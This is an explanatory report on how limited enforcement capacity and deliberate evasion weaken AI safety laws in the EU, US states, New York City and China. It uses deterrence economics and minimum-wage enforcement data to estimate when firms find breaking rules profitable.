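# Enforcement capacity and evasion as limits on AI safety regulation

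## What do AI safety rules require, and who has to enforce them?

AI safety laws require companies and other organisations to limit the harm their artificial intelligence (AI) systems may do, or to disclose what they know about it. The European Union, China and California have such laws in force, and laws in New York and Illinois will take effect on 1 January 2027. Like other laws, they change behaviour only to the extent that someone can detect and penalise violations.

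New York City passed one of the earliest of these rules, Local Law 144, in 2021. It governs software that scores or ranks people for a job or a promotion, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such software only if an auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, information about the audit is public, and the candidates have received notice.

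Suppose an employer buys a scoring program and does none of this. The city receives no filing, because the law requires none. The rejected applicant has little reason to suspect a program, since the employer also left out the notice that would have alerted her. The department takes complaints from the public, but a useful complaint has to come from someone who knows about the violation, usually someone inside the firm. Even an inspector who found the software on the company's computers would still have to establish that the law covers it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) warns that this is a "highly fact-specific" matter that depends on how much weight recruiters give the tool's output.

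### The four groups

Local Law 144 puts the duty on the organisation that uses AI. Other laws put it on the company that trained the model, or on someone in between, and this choice greatly changes how many firms an enforcer has to watch. Nobody has counted these firms, so the sizes given here are estimates based on the general shape of the market, and they are less certain for larger groups.

Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Roughly ten companies worldwide plausibly meet both tests. Developers seldom publish how much computing a model took,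 so this estimate could be off by a factor of two, but not by a factor of ten.

A publisher of open weights releases a model's trained parameters for download, so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. A few dozen organisations train capable models from scratch and release them this way, and several of these are also frontier developers. Far more people, probably hundreds of thousands, publish altered copies of somebody else's model. This larger number is close to a guess, since one person may hold several accounts and many uploads are trivial variations.

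Downstream developers modify another company's model or build a product on it, often through a paid online connection while the model stays on its maker's computers. A reasonable guess is that there are a hundred thousand worldwide, but the number may be ten times that, because a single programmer with a subscription counts as one.

Deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their own work, number in the millions. The EU alone has some thirty million businesses, most of them small or very small. If one in ten uses an AI tool, that makes three million. Any single rule applies to far fewer. Local Law 144, for example, covers only employers who score candidates for jobs in one city, though no one has a list of those either.

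The American state laws on frontier models apply almost exclusively to the smallest group, frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's version does not count companies that only use, host, license or build on other people's models as frontier developers. An open-weights publisher counts only if its model crosses the computing threshold. The EU's AI Act covers all four groups, and a downstream developer who turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one takes over the original provider's duties.

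### The rules

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It separates general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products, from the systems people build with them. The rules for systems are stricter where the risk is higher. The Act bans certain practices, imposes heavy obligations on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and exam scoring, and sets disclosure rules for chatbots and synthetic media. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It delayed the main high-risk duties by at least a year, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late, and added bans on generating child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

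The European Commission's AI Office has sole charge of general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office also supervises AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and those inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most of the rest.

New York and Illinois borrowed most of California's definitions and added a duty to register. The final form of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois penalties in the table come from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology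 reseller to governments.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duty and dates | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
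|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of such models in the EU | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content; risk assessment for the most capable. Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | AI Office | €15m or 3% of world turnover |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Risk management, documentation, human oversight. From 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products | National authorities; AI Office for some systems | €15m or 3% |
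| EU AI Act, transparency | Providers and deployers of chatbots and generators | Disclosure to users, labels on deepfakes, machine-readable marks. Since 2 August 2026; marking by older generators since 2 December 2026 | As above | €15m or 3% |
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Anyone who supplies or uses the system | No social scoring, harmful manipulation and so on. Since 2 February 2025; intimate images and child abuse material since 2 December 2026 | As above | €35m or 7% |
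| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Public safety framework and model reports; incident reports within 15 days. Since 1 January 2026 | Attorney General | $1m per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Similar duties, plus registration; incident reports within 72 hours. From 1 January 2027 | Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | $1m, then $3m per violation; $1,000 a day for not registering |
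| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Registration from 1 January 2027; safety framework and yearly outside audit from 1 January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency; Attorney General | $1m, then $3m per violation |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Yearly bias audit, publication, notice to candidates. Enforcement since 5 July 2023 | DCWP | $500, then $1,500 per violation |
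| China's generative AI measures | Providers of public services that could sway opinion | Security assessment and algorithm filing. Since 15 August 2023 | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension of service, plus fines under other laws |

The maximum fine in Europe is the higher of the two amounts, but for smaller firms that breach the high-risk or transparency rules, it is the lower. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €60,000 for such a breach. The 2026 amendment extended this relief to somewhat larger companies, called "small mid-caps".

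New York City's small fines can add up because each day's use of an unaudited tool is a separate violation, according to the text of the law on intro.nyc, a site that tracks city legislation. A full year of use could cost an employer as much as $546,500. California's $1 million fine, by contrast, is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to owe it. Whether either fine deters anyone also depends on the odds of getting caught.

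The California and New York laws require even frontier developers with revenues under $500 million to publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but their penalty sections name only large frontier developers. In California, only the Attorney General may sue for the penalty, and New York's statute gives private citizens no right to sue.

### Breaking a rule, dodging it and policing it

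Non-compliance is any failure to do what a rule requires, whether deliberate or from ignorance. A ten-person recruitment agency in Manhattan that has never heard of Local Law 144 is non-compliant from the first day it uses purchased CV-scoring software without an audit.

Evasion is deliberate and unlawful, and usually involves some effort to avoid detection. The same agency would be evading the law if its manager had read the law, skipped the audit and told staff to keep quiet about the software.

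A firm avoids a rule when it lawfully arranges its affairs so that the rule does not apply, against the rule's purpose. For example, a developer might stop a training run just short of 10²⁶ operations. California and New York have closed off one version of this by counting the developer's later fine-tuning toward the total. Hiring more inspectors does not stop avoidance, because only redrafting the rule can. By contrast, a letter may be enough to make the recruiter who did not know the rule comply.

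Enforcement capacity is the staff, money, legal powers, technical skill and access that a regulator can use to find and act on breaches. The EU's AI Office now has much of this on paper. Under the 2026 amendment, its officials may enter the business premises of companies whose systems they supervise, copy and seal records, order a company to give them access to its system, and hire outside experts. They may also bill a company for the cost of pursuing its breach. The Office is also promised "adequate resources" under the amendment, but the amount depends on the EU's ordinary budget procedure.

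EU member states had to name their national authorities by 2 August 2025. Seven months later, the Commission's list showed contact points for eight of the 27 countries, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service. To fund its new office, New York will divide the running costs among the large frontier developers.

### What a breach looks like from outside

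The enforcement capacity a rule needs depends heavily on what it requires. A duty to publish a document is the easiest to enforce, because anyone can check online. If a well-known developer has no safety framework on its website, journalists and rivals can see that as easily as the Attorney General can.

This works only when outsiders know that the duty applies. Developers hold the information about their training compute, and California's legislators evidently saw the difficulty. They told the state's Department of Technology to consider, in its yearly advice on the definitions, whether anyone besides the developer can verify who is covered. The problem is worse for Local Law 144, which is also partly a publication duty. When an employer's website shows no audit, a visitor cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or doesn't use scoring software.

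Publishing a framework also does not ensure that anyone checks its contents. A large developer breaks the California law if it fails to follow its own framework, but that failure happens in meetings and on internal servers, where outsiders can't easily see it.

A registration duty gives the regulator a list of only those who registered, so finding the rest requires a second list. If the duty covers ten well-known companies, an official could write that list from memory. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) also requires the state to publish the names of those who have filed, so others can notice who is missing. With thousands of small chatbot services, the second list has to come from app stores, web searches or complaints. China's regulators face this harder task in enforcing their filing duty, though it helps that a service offered to the public cannot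 hide completely and still find users.

Limits on what a model may do are the hardest rules to police, as the ban on AI-generated intimate images shows. If an app advertises that it undresses people in photographs, its marketing is the evidence. For a general image generator, the ban applies only if such pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards are inadequate. An enforcer therefore has to run the system, try the known ways around its filters, and judge the result against the state of the art. If somebody makes these pictures at home with a downloaded model, enforcers have nothing to find until a picture circulates.

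Some breaches of the European transparency duties are easier for users to notice than others. Any user can ask a chatbot whether it is a machine, but an unlabelled deepfake looks like ordinary footage, and the more convincing it is, the less likely anyone is to report the missing label.

Legislators have tried to make up for this by encouraging insiders to report problems. California protects employees who work on safety risks when they report a danger or a violation, and the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Deadlines for reporting incidents are of limited help, because the 15 days in California and the 72 hours in New York start only when the developer itself discovers an incident. Illinois goes furthest by requiring large developers, from 2028, to give an outside auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, unredacted, every year, although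 the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

A regulator that has to wait for a tip can also learn of an infringement too late to act. The AI Office's powers over the systems it supervises expire five years after an infringement, or five years after it ends if it was a continuing one.

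## When does it pay to break a rule?

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, treated breaking the law as a choice like any other. A person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using the same time and money elsewhere. Expected utility is the average satisfaction across the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Offenders need not have different motives from other people, because differences in costs and benefits are enough to explain their choices. Economists have since applied the idea to firms, for which utility mostly means profit.

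### The deterrence condition

Take a firm that earns a profit R in a year if it complies with some rule. Breaking the rule saves it c, the cost of complying. There is a chance p, the detection probability, that the regulator finds the breach and acts on it during the year. The firm then pays a fine F and suffers other losses L, such as lawyers' fees, lost customers or the withdrawal of a product. So a firm that breaks the rule ends the year with R + c if nobody catches it, and with R + c − F − L if somebody does. Weighting the two outcomes by their chances gives its expected profit:

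(1 − p)(R + c) + p(R + c − F − L) = R + c − p(F + L)

Complying brings in R for certain. It is the better choice when R is larger than R + c − p(F + L), and cancelling R from both sides leaves the deterrence condition:

c < p(F + L)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that testing and paperwork would cost a software company €100,000 a year. The fine for skipping them is €1 million, and detection would cost the company another €200,000 in legal fees and lost contracts. If the detection probability is 5%, the expected loss is €60,000, so breaking the rule saves the company €40,000 on average. It would comply if the detection probability rose above 8.3% (€100,000 divided by €1.2 million), or if the probability stayed at 5% and the fine rose above €1.8 million.

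In this formula, doubling p has the same effect as doubling F + L. Governments may therefore be tempted to raise fines instead of catching more offenders, because catching them takes police and judges while a larger fine costs the state almost nothing. Becker suggested that this was why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few offenders and punished them severely. But judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment looks excessive.

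Compliance costs differ between firms, so a given level of enforcement deters some and not others. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of research on pollution law, calculates the share of firms that comply as the share whose costs are below the expected penalty. If costs were spread evenly between zero and €200,000, an expected penalty of €60,000 would bring 30% of firms into compliance. Slightly stronger enforcement adds only the firms whose costs are just above the existing expected penalty, and there may be many of them or hardly any.

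The condition is simpler for minimum-wage law, because the employer saves the amount underpaid and the penalty usually grows with that amount. Suppose an employer underpays by W dollars and would pay k dollars in total, back wages included, for each dollar underpaid. Then c is W and F + L is kW, so the condition becomes W < pkW, or p > 1/k. Stansbury (2024), in *Incentives to Comply with the Minimum Wage in the US and UK*, credits this version to Chang and Ehrlich (1985) and cites an earlier treatment by Ashenfelter and Smith (1979).

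If the employer only has to hand over the wages it owed, k is 1, and it ends up no worse off than if it had obeyed the law, even if it is certain to be caught. If it must pay the same amount again in damages, k is 2, and the chance of detection must exceed 50% for breaking the law to lose money. If k is 10, a chance of just over 10% is enough.

This formula no longer includes the size of the underpayment, so an employer who gains by underpaying a little gains more by underpaying a lot. Flat fines, which are the same for small and large breaches, have a similar effect. Heyes explains that once a firm has decided to break a rule, how far it goes depends only on how fast the penalty rises with the size of the breach. A flat fine therefore gives an offender no reason to stop at a small breach.

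### Risk, reputation, ignorance and empty pockets

The derivation treats a 5% chance of losing €1.2 million as equivalent to a certain loss of €60,000. A large company that runs many such risks may well see it that way, but an owner with most of her savings in the firm probably won't. Suppose she would have €1.3 million if the firm complied, and that halving her wealth would hurt her equally whether she was rich or poor (economists model this by taking the logarithm of wealth). Breaking the rule leaves her with €1.4 million, or with €200,000 if an inspector finds out. She complies once the detection probability exceeds 3.8%, compared with 8.3% for the company, so a 5% chance of detection deters her but not the company.

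Becker showed that when offenders dislike risk, a larger punishment deters them more than an equal percentage rise in the odds of conviction, and that the reverse is true when they like risk. He cited studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, which found that the odds of conviction mattered more. That would mean those offenders like risk, but findings about crimes such as robbery and car theft are a poor guide to how companies behave.

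Damage to reputation belongs in L, and it varies widely between firms. American and British authorities publish the names of employers who underpay, but Stansbury leaves reputation out of her calculations. She argues that publicity barely hurts firms that never deal with the public or have little brand value, and that a law relying on it would put firms with a good name at a disadvantage. Publicity would likewise hurt a well-known AI developer more than the anonymous seller of a chatbot app.

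A firm that has never heard of a rule does not calculate whether to break it. Stansbury accepts that some employers underpay by mistake, but argues that heavier penalties reduce such ignorance by giving firms more reason to find out what the law requires. She cites two studies of American states in which higher penalties reduced violations. Other firms know the law but misjudge the odds of being caught. Since p in the condition is then the firm's own guess, an inspection that no other firm hears about deters only the firm inspected. Some firms would comply even without enforcement. Heyes notes that models of how much firms report about their own breaches still predict some reporting when every enforcement variable is set to zero.

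The most damaging exception concerns firms that cannot pay. A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to cover the penalty. Heyes traces this idea to Steven Shavell's work in 1986. A firm can lose no more than it owns, so its assets replace F + L in the condition whenever they are smaller. If the software company had only €300,000 in assets, it would comply only if the probability of detection exceeded 33%, and raising the fine from €1 million to €10 million would make no difference. With less than €100,000, it would gain by breaking the rule even if detection were certain, provided that it had already spent or paid out what it saved.

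Some companies put themselves in this position deliberately. According to Heyes, Ringleb and Wiggins (1992) found evidence that large American corporations had moved environmentally risky work into subsidiaries with few assets. A legal cap on fines has a similar effect. The AI Act's limit of €60,000 for a start-up with a turnover of €2 million cannot by itself deter a breach that saves more than €60,000, however good the inspectors are.

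### Why firms comply when fines are tiny

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington drew attention to a puzzle in American pollution control. Firms complied most of the time, even though regulators seldom penalised the violations they found and the penalties were small compared with the cost of complying. Heyes reports that in an average year the Connecticut authorities recorded 800 violations and imposed penalties in 21 cases, averaging $221, or less than $6 for each known violation. An early White House study of air pollution found that 65% of industrial sources broke the limits, but only 11% of the time.

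Bad data may explain part of the puzzle. Agencies tend to count a source as compliant until somebody shows otherwise. In 1979 the General Accounting Office, the federal government's auditor, estimated that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. If that figure is close to typical, there is much less compliance to explain.

Harrington's own explanation was that inspectors treat past offenders more harshly. Suppose that complying costs a firm €100 a year, the law caps the fine at €80, and inspectors visit every year. A firm that faced the fine at every visit would always break the rule and pay, since €80 is less than €100. Now suppose the inspectors keep a lenient list and a strict list. A firm on the lenient list that breaks the rule pays nothing but moves to the strict list. A firm on the strict list pays €80 if it breaks the rule and returns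 to the lenient list if it complies.

The cheapest course for the firm is to comply when it is on the strict list and break the rule when it is on the lenient one. This costs €100 every second year, an average of €50 a year, while staying on the strict list and paying the fines would cost €80 a year. So the firm complies half the time and never pays a fine, even though the fine is smaller than the cost of complying. Heyes calls this penalty leverage: the prospect of lenient treatment next year adds to the deterrent effect of the fine.

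The argument assumes that all firms are alike and that the regulator knows their costs. Raymond (1999) showed in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* that the result does not necessarily hold when the regulator does not know those costs. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) moved laboratory participants between two groups with different inspection odds and fines in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. Compliance shifted between the groups less sharply than Harrington's model predicts, which they attributed to people calculating imperfectly.

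Evidence from actual factories is more favourable. The US Environmental Protection Agency imposes high fines on repeat air polluters and classes them as high-priority violators. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated what would happen if the agency stopped treating repeat polluters more harshly. Pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and keeping the damage constant would require fines to rise by 519%. These estimates depend on a model of when plants invest in cleaner equipment, but the effect is large enough to remain even if the estimates are well off.

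Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing revisiting the Harrington paradox*, argued that inspectors can also trade leniency in one place for compliance in another. Suppose a firm has two plants, and at each one complying costs €15 and the maximum fine is €10. The firm would rather pay €20 in fines than €30 to comply. If the inspector offers to ignore one plant in exchange for compliance at the other, the firm accepts, because it then pays €15 instead of €20.

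Heyes and Rickman's bargain needs a firm that the inspector can penalise in more than one place or under more than one rule, while Harrington's scheme needs an inspector who deals with the same firm repeatedly. A seller who can close one online service and open another under a new name has no record to protect.

### Firms that change the breach

Firms can also reduce their chance of being caught. Heyes describes polluters who add harmless, redundant equipment so that an inspector's samples are more likely to come up clean. In his own model, more frequent inspections can increase pollution because they push firms to invest in being hard to inspect, so he recommends fewer, more thorough visits. Sometimes detection becomes easier instead. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) model an AI company that must remove people's data from a trained model, which makes the model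 less accurate. As deletion requests increase, the company deletes data less thoroughly, which makes the breach easier to detect, so the auditor can inspect less.

*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a firm that can respond to a penalty by changing how it breaks the rule. The regulator first commits to a detection technology, and the firm then decides whether to engage in the harmful conduct. If the regulator detects and penalises the breach, the firm can stop, or it can pay to redesign the breach so that the regulator has to detect the new version from scratch. With limited penalties, three outcomes are possible: the firm complies from the start, does harm until the regulator recognises the breach, or keeps redesigning it.

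In a made-up example, a firm earns €10,000 a month from harmful conduct, pays €30,000 for each penalty and spends €20,000 on each redesign. If the regulator takes twelve months to detect each version, a redesign earns €120,000 and costs €50,000 including the penalty, so the firm carries on. If better monitoring cuts the delay to six months, a redesign still earns €60,000, so the firm keeps redesigning. The regulator then has two cases a year instead of one, and the harm still continues all year. If the delay drops below five months, redesigning no longer pays and the firm stops after its first penalty. Below three months, the firm never starts, because the first penalty would exceed what it earned.

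The model's main result is that extra monitoring reduces harm only if investment passes a threshold. Below the threshold, it may just give the regulator more work. The firm's own use of AI raises the threshold if it makes redesign cheaper. If a redesign had cost €5,000 in the example, the regulator would have had to detect each version within three and a half months to stop it. Human review can also become the bottleneck. Jin and colleagues find that when software flags suspected breaches and a few officials have to check them, the rate of false alarms matters as much as the number of breaches flagged.

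The result depends on penalties being limited and on the redesigned breach counting as new. Redesign would be less attractive if the regulator could use the first finding against the company in later cases, by raising the fine each time or barring it from the market. Fast, cheap redesign is plausible for software, where a developer whose app is removed can release a slightly different one.

### What firms learn when no inspector comes

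In the models so far, the firm knows how active the regulator is. In Lukyanov's (2026) *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, the firm has to infer this from whether audits happen. The inspector is either constrained, and can audit only at a low fixed rate, or functioning, and chooses between low and high effort in each period. The firm is either committed, and always complies, or strategic, and chooses in each period whether to break the rule. Neither player knows the other's type.

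The two move at the same time, and both then see whether an audit takes place. An audit detects a violation with probability d < 1. Detection ends the relationship, as when a firm loses its licence. An undetected violation earns the firm g, and a detected one costs it f. If only the current period mattered, breaking the rule would be profitable whenever the chance of an audit was below g/[d(g + f)]. This is the deterrence condition again, with p split into the chance of an audit and the chance that the audit detects the violation.

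In Lukyanov's numerical example, breaking the rule is worthwhile for a firm if it expects an audit with a probability below 22%. A constrained inspector audits 2% of the time, and a functioning one audits 20% of the time on low effort and 80% on high effort. The firm initially thinks both types are equally likely. If it assumes that a functioning inspector would make a high effort, it expects an audit with a probability of 41%. After a period without an audit, the firm thinks a constrained inspector is more likely, because a functioning one on high effort would probably have audited. By Bayes' rule, the expected probability of an audit falls to 15%, which is below the threshold.

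Lukyanov's main result is that after enough missed audits in a row, every strategic firm violates, even though any functioning inspector is by then making its maximum effort. The inspector's ability to audit has not changed, but the firm no longer believes in it. A clean audit can undo this by showing that the inspector can carry one out, and it also makes the firm look more honest.

A firm that thinks about the future may hold back after a single missed audit, since detection would end a profitable relationship. It may take a very long run of missed audits before the firm violates. Lukyanov proves that 61 in a row are enough in the example if the players value the next period's payoffs at half of today's, and 9,892 if they value them at 99%. Firms may start to violate much earlier, and the proof gives no useful estimate of how often they would.

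All this assumes that a constrained inspector audits less often than a functioning one, even when the functioning one makes little effort. If the two audited equally often in that case, a firm could not tell from a missed audit which kind of inspector it faced. The firm must also be able to see when audits take place. A regime of routine fines, after which business goes on as usual, would need a different model.

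If two inspectorates have the same average audit rate, the one with the higher minimum and the lower peak loses less credibility when audits don't happen. Suppose the constrained inspector's rate in the example rose from 2% to 10% and the functioning inspector's maximum fell from 80% to 72%. The firm would still start out expecting audits 41% of the time. After one missed audit, however, it would expect them 25% of the time instead of 15%, and breaking the rule would still not pay in the short run. The two arrangements may not cost the same, and Lukyanov does not claim they would.

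### The numbers the theory leaves open

A regulator cannot get a value for p from any of these models. Becker defined p as convictions divided by all offences, and nobody can count undiscovered offences. Lukyanov's audit rates are illustrations, and the threshold that Jin and colleagues describe depends on how quickly a regulator would catch a firm in practice. L is no easier to estimate. It depends on each firm's customers, investors and legal bills, and it can be observed only in the firms that regulators catch, which may not resemble the rest.

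Researchers can partly check whether this condition holds. If they know c and the recorded penalties, they can divide c by the penalty to find the detection probability above which complying costs less than breaking the rule. Inspection records then give a rough idea of whether the actual probability is close to that threshold. Stansbury did this for the minimum wage in the United States and Britain.

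## How often are minimum-wage laws broken, and why?

Enforcing the minimum wage is a lot like enforcing a rule on the organisations that use AI. Federal wage laws cover more than 12 million American workplaces, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. Most of them are small, and the federal government has only a few hundred investigators. But underpayment is easier to measure than most breaches of AI law. Researchers can compare a worker's hourly pay with the legal minimum without asking the employer, and economists have done so since the 1970s.

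Minimum-wage violations are an imperfect guide to how often firms would break AI rules. Wages are a large part of a small firm's costs, so underpaying staff is probably more tempting than skipping an audit or a filing. But an underpaid worker can see her own pay, while a job applicant may never learn that a program scored her, so AI violations may be harder to detect.

### Why the published rates differ so much

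Estimates of non-compliance run from about 3% to 85%, mainly because researchers count different things.

| What researchers counted | Out of whom or what | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US workers earning less than their state's minimum, 2021–23 | Everyone with a right to the minimum | 3.3% |
| US workers earning less than the minimum, in a typical year | Low-wage workers | 17% |
| UK workers earning less than the minimum, 2019 | Workers earning at most 5p an hour above the minimum | Over 22% |
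| US workers with any pay violation in a given week | Frontline workers in low-wage industries in three cities | 68% |
| US fast-food outlets with any breach of federal wage law | Outlets inspected at random | 40% |
| US garment workplaces with any breach of federal wage law | Workplaces inspected at random | 85% |

The two lowest figures, 3.3% and 17%, describe nearly the same people. In *Powers and Practices in Labor Standards Enforcement*, Galvin, Shepherd and colleagues (2025) estimate that the 3.3% represents 11 million underpaid workers over three years, or about 3.7 million a year. The 17% represents 4.2 million a year. It is five times as high because it is a share of low-wage workers only, which leaves out teachers, engineers and others paid well above the minimum. In an earlier study, Galvin counted anyone who earned up to one and a half times the minimum as low-wage.

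Stansbury's British figure comes from the Low Pay Commission, which advises the government on the minimum wage. The commission calls workers "covered" only if they earn no more than 5p an hour above the minimum, while Galvin and colleagues use the word for everyone the law protects. The commission estimates that British employers underpaid 439,000 people in April 2018. That is more than a fifth of the roughly two million covered workers, but only about 1.5% of Britain's roughly 28 million employees. More than a third of the workers underpaid in 2019 were losing over 62p an hour.

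The 40% and 85% figures are shares of workplaces. An outlet with thirty staff counts as a violator if it fails to pay one of them for overtime, so the share of workers who lose money could be much lower. Fast food and clothing manufacture are also among the worst-paid industries, so neither shows how often employers in general break the law.

### How researchers measure underpayment

Galvin and colleagues used the Current Population Survey, for which government interviewers contact about 60,000 households a month. Hourly workers report their rate of pay. For other workers, the researchers divided usual weekly earnings by usual weekly hours. They compared each worker's hourly wage with the state's minimum for that month and counted a violation only if the wage was more than 25 cents below it, because people round their answers. They excluded workers who were legally exempt or gave implausible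 answers, such as a wage below $1 an hour.

Some errors make underpayment look more common than it is. Many more workers earn exactly the minimum than earn less, so if even a few of them remember their wage as 30 cents lower than it is, they can add noticeably to the count. When people decline to give a wage, statisticians estimate it. Clemens and Strain (2020), in *Understanding "Wage Theft"*, note that the estimate can meet the federal minimum but fall below the minimum in the state where the person works. In their data, wages were estimated for 23 million of the 60 million untipped hourly workers.

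Other errors hide underpayment. The survey reaches too few undocumented immigrants, who are especially likely to be underpaid, and some low-income men greatly overstate their earnings. Unpaid hours are also easy to miss, because an hourly worker who is paid the legal rate for 40 hours of a 45-hour week will probably report the legal rate. Galvin and colleagues think that, on balance, their estimates are too low.

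Annette Bernhardt and colleagues tried to reach the workers that official surveys miss. Their 62 field staff interviewed 4,387 low-wage workers in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, in 13 languages. The 68% in the table comes from this study, and is high partly because it includes every kind of pay violation. The workers affected lost an average of 15% of their wages. Nobody has repeated the study, probably because of its cost.

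The British estimate of 439,000 comes from a survey in which employers report on their own payrolls. Stansbury points out that such a survey leaves out deliberate underpayment and the informal economy, so it mostly picks up mistakes. A survey of British workers found substantially more underpayment.

Random inspections don't rely on anyone's memory or on complaints. But inspectors can only sample workplaces they know about, and a careful employer may have doctored the time sheets. Random inspections are also too expensive to use in every industry.

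### What an employer pays when caught

Stansbury collected every case from 2005 to July 2023 in which the Wage and Hour Division, the part of the Department of Labor that enforces federal wage law, found that an employer owed back wages for breaking minimum-wage or overtime rules. There were 160,992 cases. The public database doesn't record damages, so she obtained that data through a freedom-of-information request.

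An employer that the division catches must pay the back wages. During those years the division could also demand an equal amount in "liquidated damages" and fine repeat or wilful offenders. It seldom did either. Fewer than 1% of cases before 2012 led to damages, although the share had passed 30% by 2022–23. About 89% of cases involved first offenders whom the division did not consider wilful, and the law does not allow it to fine them. Of the employers it could fine, 41% paid no fine.

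The fines were small. Half of the repeat offenders who had not acted wilfully paid fines of 2 cents or less for each dollar they had underpaid. The median for repeat offenders who had acted wilfully was 29 cents. Between 1994 and 2020, American courts convicted 38 defendants of these offences, fined four of them and sent none to prison.

Stansbury used these records to calculate what a typical first offender pays for each dollar of underpayment. The employer owes $1 in back wages. Between 2015 and 2023 the division sought damages from about 19% of first offenders, which adds 19 cents on average. It judged nearly 4% of first offenders wilful and fined them an average of 40 cents per dollar of underpayment, which adds another 1.5 cents. The total is $1.205. Under the deterrence condition, complying would be cheaper only if the employer expected at least an 83% chance of getting caught (1 ÷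 1.205).

| Who gets caught | Cost per dollar or pound underpaid | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Typical first offender | $1.205 | 83% |
| Typical repeat offender | $1.93 | 52% |
| Wilful first offender | $2.09 | 48% |
| Wilful repeat offender | $2.56 | 39% |
| Wilful repeat offender with an exceptionally high fine | $6.06 | 17% |
| US employer that loses a private lawsuit | $4.00 | 25% |
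| Typical British offender | £1.78 | 56% |

A lawsuit costs more because courts normally award the damages as well as the back wages. Stansbury also assumes that the lawyers on each side cost about as much as the back wages. In Britain the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), enforces the minimum wage. The full penalty is twice the unpaid wages, or half that for an employer who pays within 14 days. But HMRC lets some employers, 27% in the two years to March 2019, correct their mistakes without a penalty, so the average penalty was only 78p per pound of unpaid wages.

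The 83% chance of detection needed to deter a firm is probably an underestimate. Employers who are caught often repay less than they withheld, because their records are poor, the claim has partly expired or the parties settle. Underpaying the lowest-paid staff may also let a firm hold down the wages of those just above them. Stansbury calculates that this could raise the saving to $1.25 for each dollar underpaid. A typical first offender would then profit even if detection were certain, since getting caught costs only $1.205 for each dollar. Firms whose staff work harder or stay longer when they earn more save less than a dollar for each dollar underpaid, so a lower chance of detection would deter them.

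American penalties have weakened since Stansbury collected her data. In June 2025 the division stopped seeking damages outside court (U.S. Department of Labor, *US Department of Labor to end practice of seeking liquidated damages*, 2025). Without those 19 cents, the typical first offender pays about $1.015 for each dollar underpaid, and would need to expect a 99% chance of detection to have a financial reason to comply. The department has also relaunched a programme that lets employers report their own violations and avoid additional penalties.

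Even so, the division's fines reached a ten-year high in fiscal year 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wage-Hour Penalties Surge by Millions as DOL Closes Fewer Cases* (2026). But only 18% of that year's back wages and penalties came from violations found in the same year. The totals therefore mostly reflect earlier inspections, and the effect of the weaker rules may not appear for some time.

### The odds of getting caught

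Stansbury estimated the probability of detection in fast food, where the data are unusually good. Inspectors visit about 0.8% of the outlets of the twenty largest brands each year. For every 100,000 outlets, they visit 800 and, because they choose places that look suspicious, find violations at 69% of them, or 552. The random inspections imply that 40,000 of the 100,000 are breaking the law, so a violator has a 1.4% chance of being caught in a year. If inspectors chose outlets at random, the chance would be 0.8%.

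Inspectors can recover wages from as far back as three years, so the chance that they recover a given underpaid dollar is about 4%. An employer who is caught pays $1.205 for each dollar underpaid, so underpaying by a dollar costs about 5 cents on average. At these odds, the typical offender would have to pay about $24 per dollar underpaid when caught before complying became cheaper.

These inputs are more than ten years old and come from large chains, so a family restaurant might face quite different odds. If inspectors missed some violators in the random sample, the true odds are lower than 1.4%.

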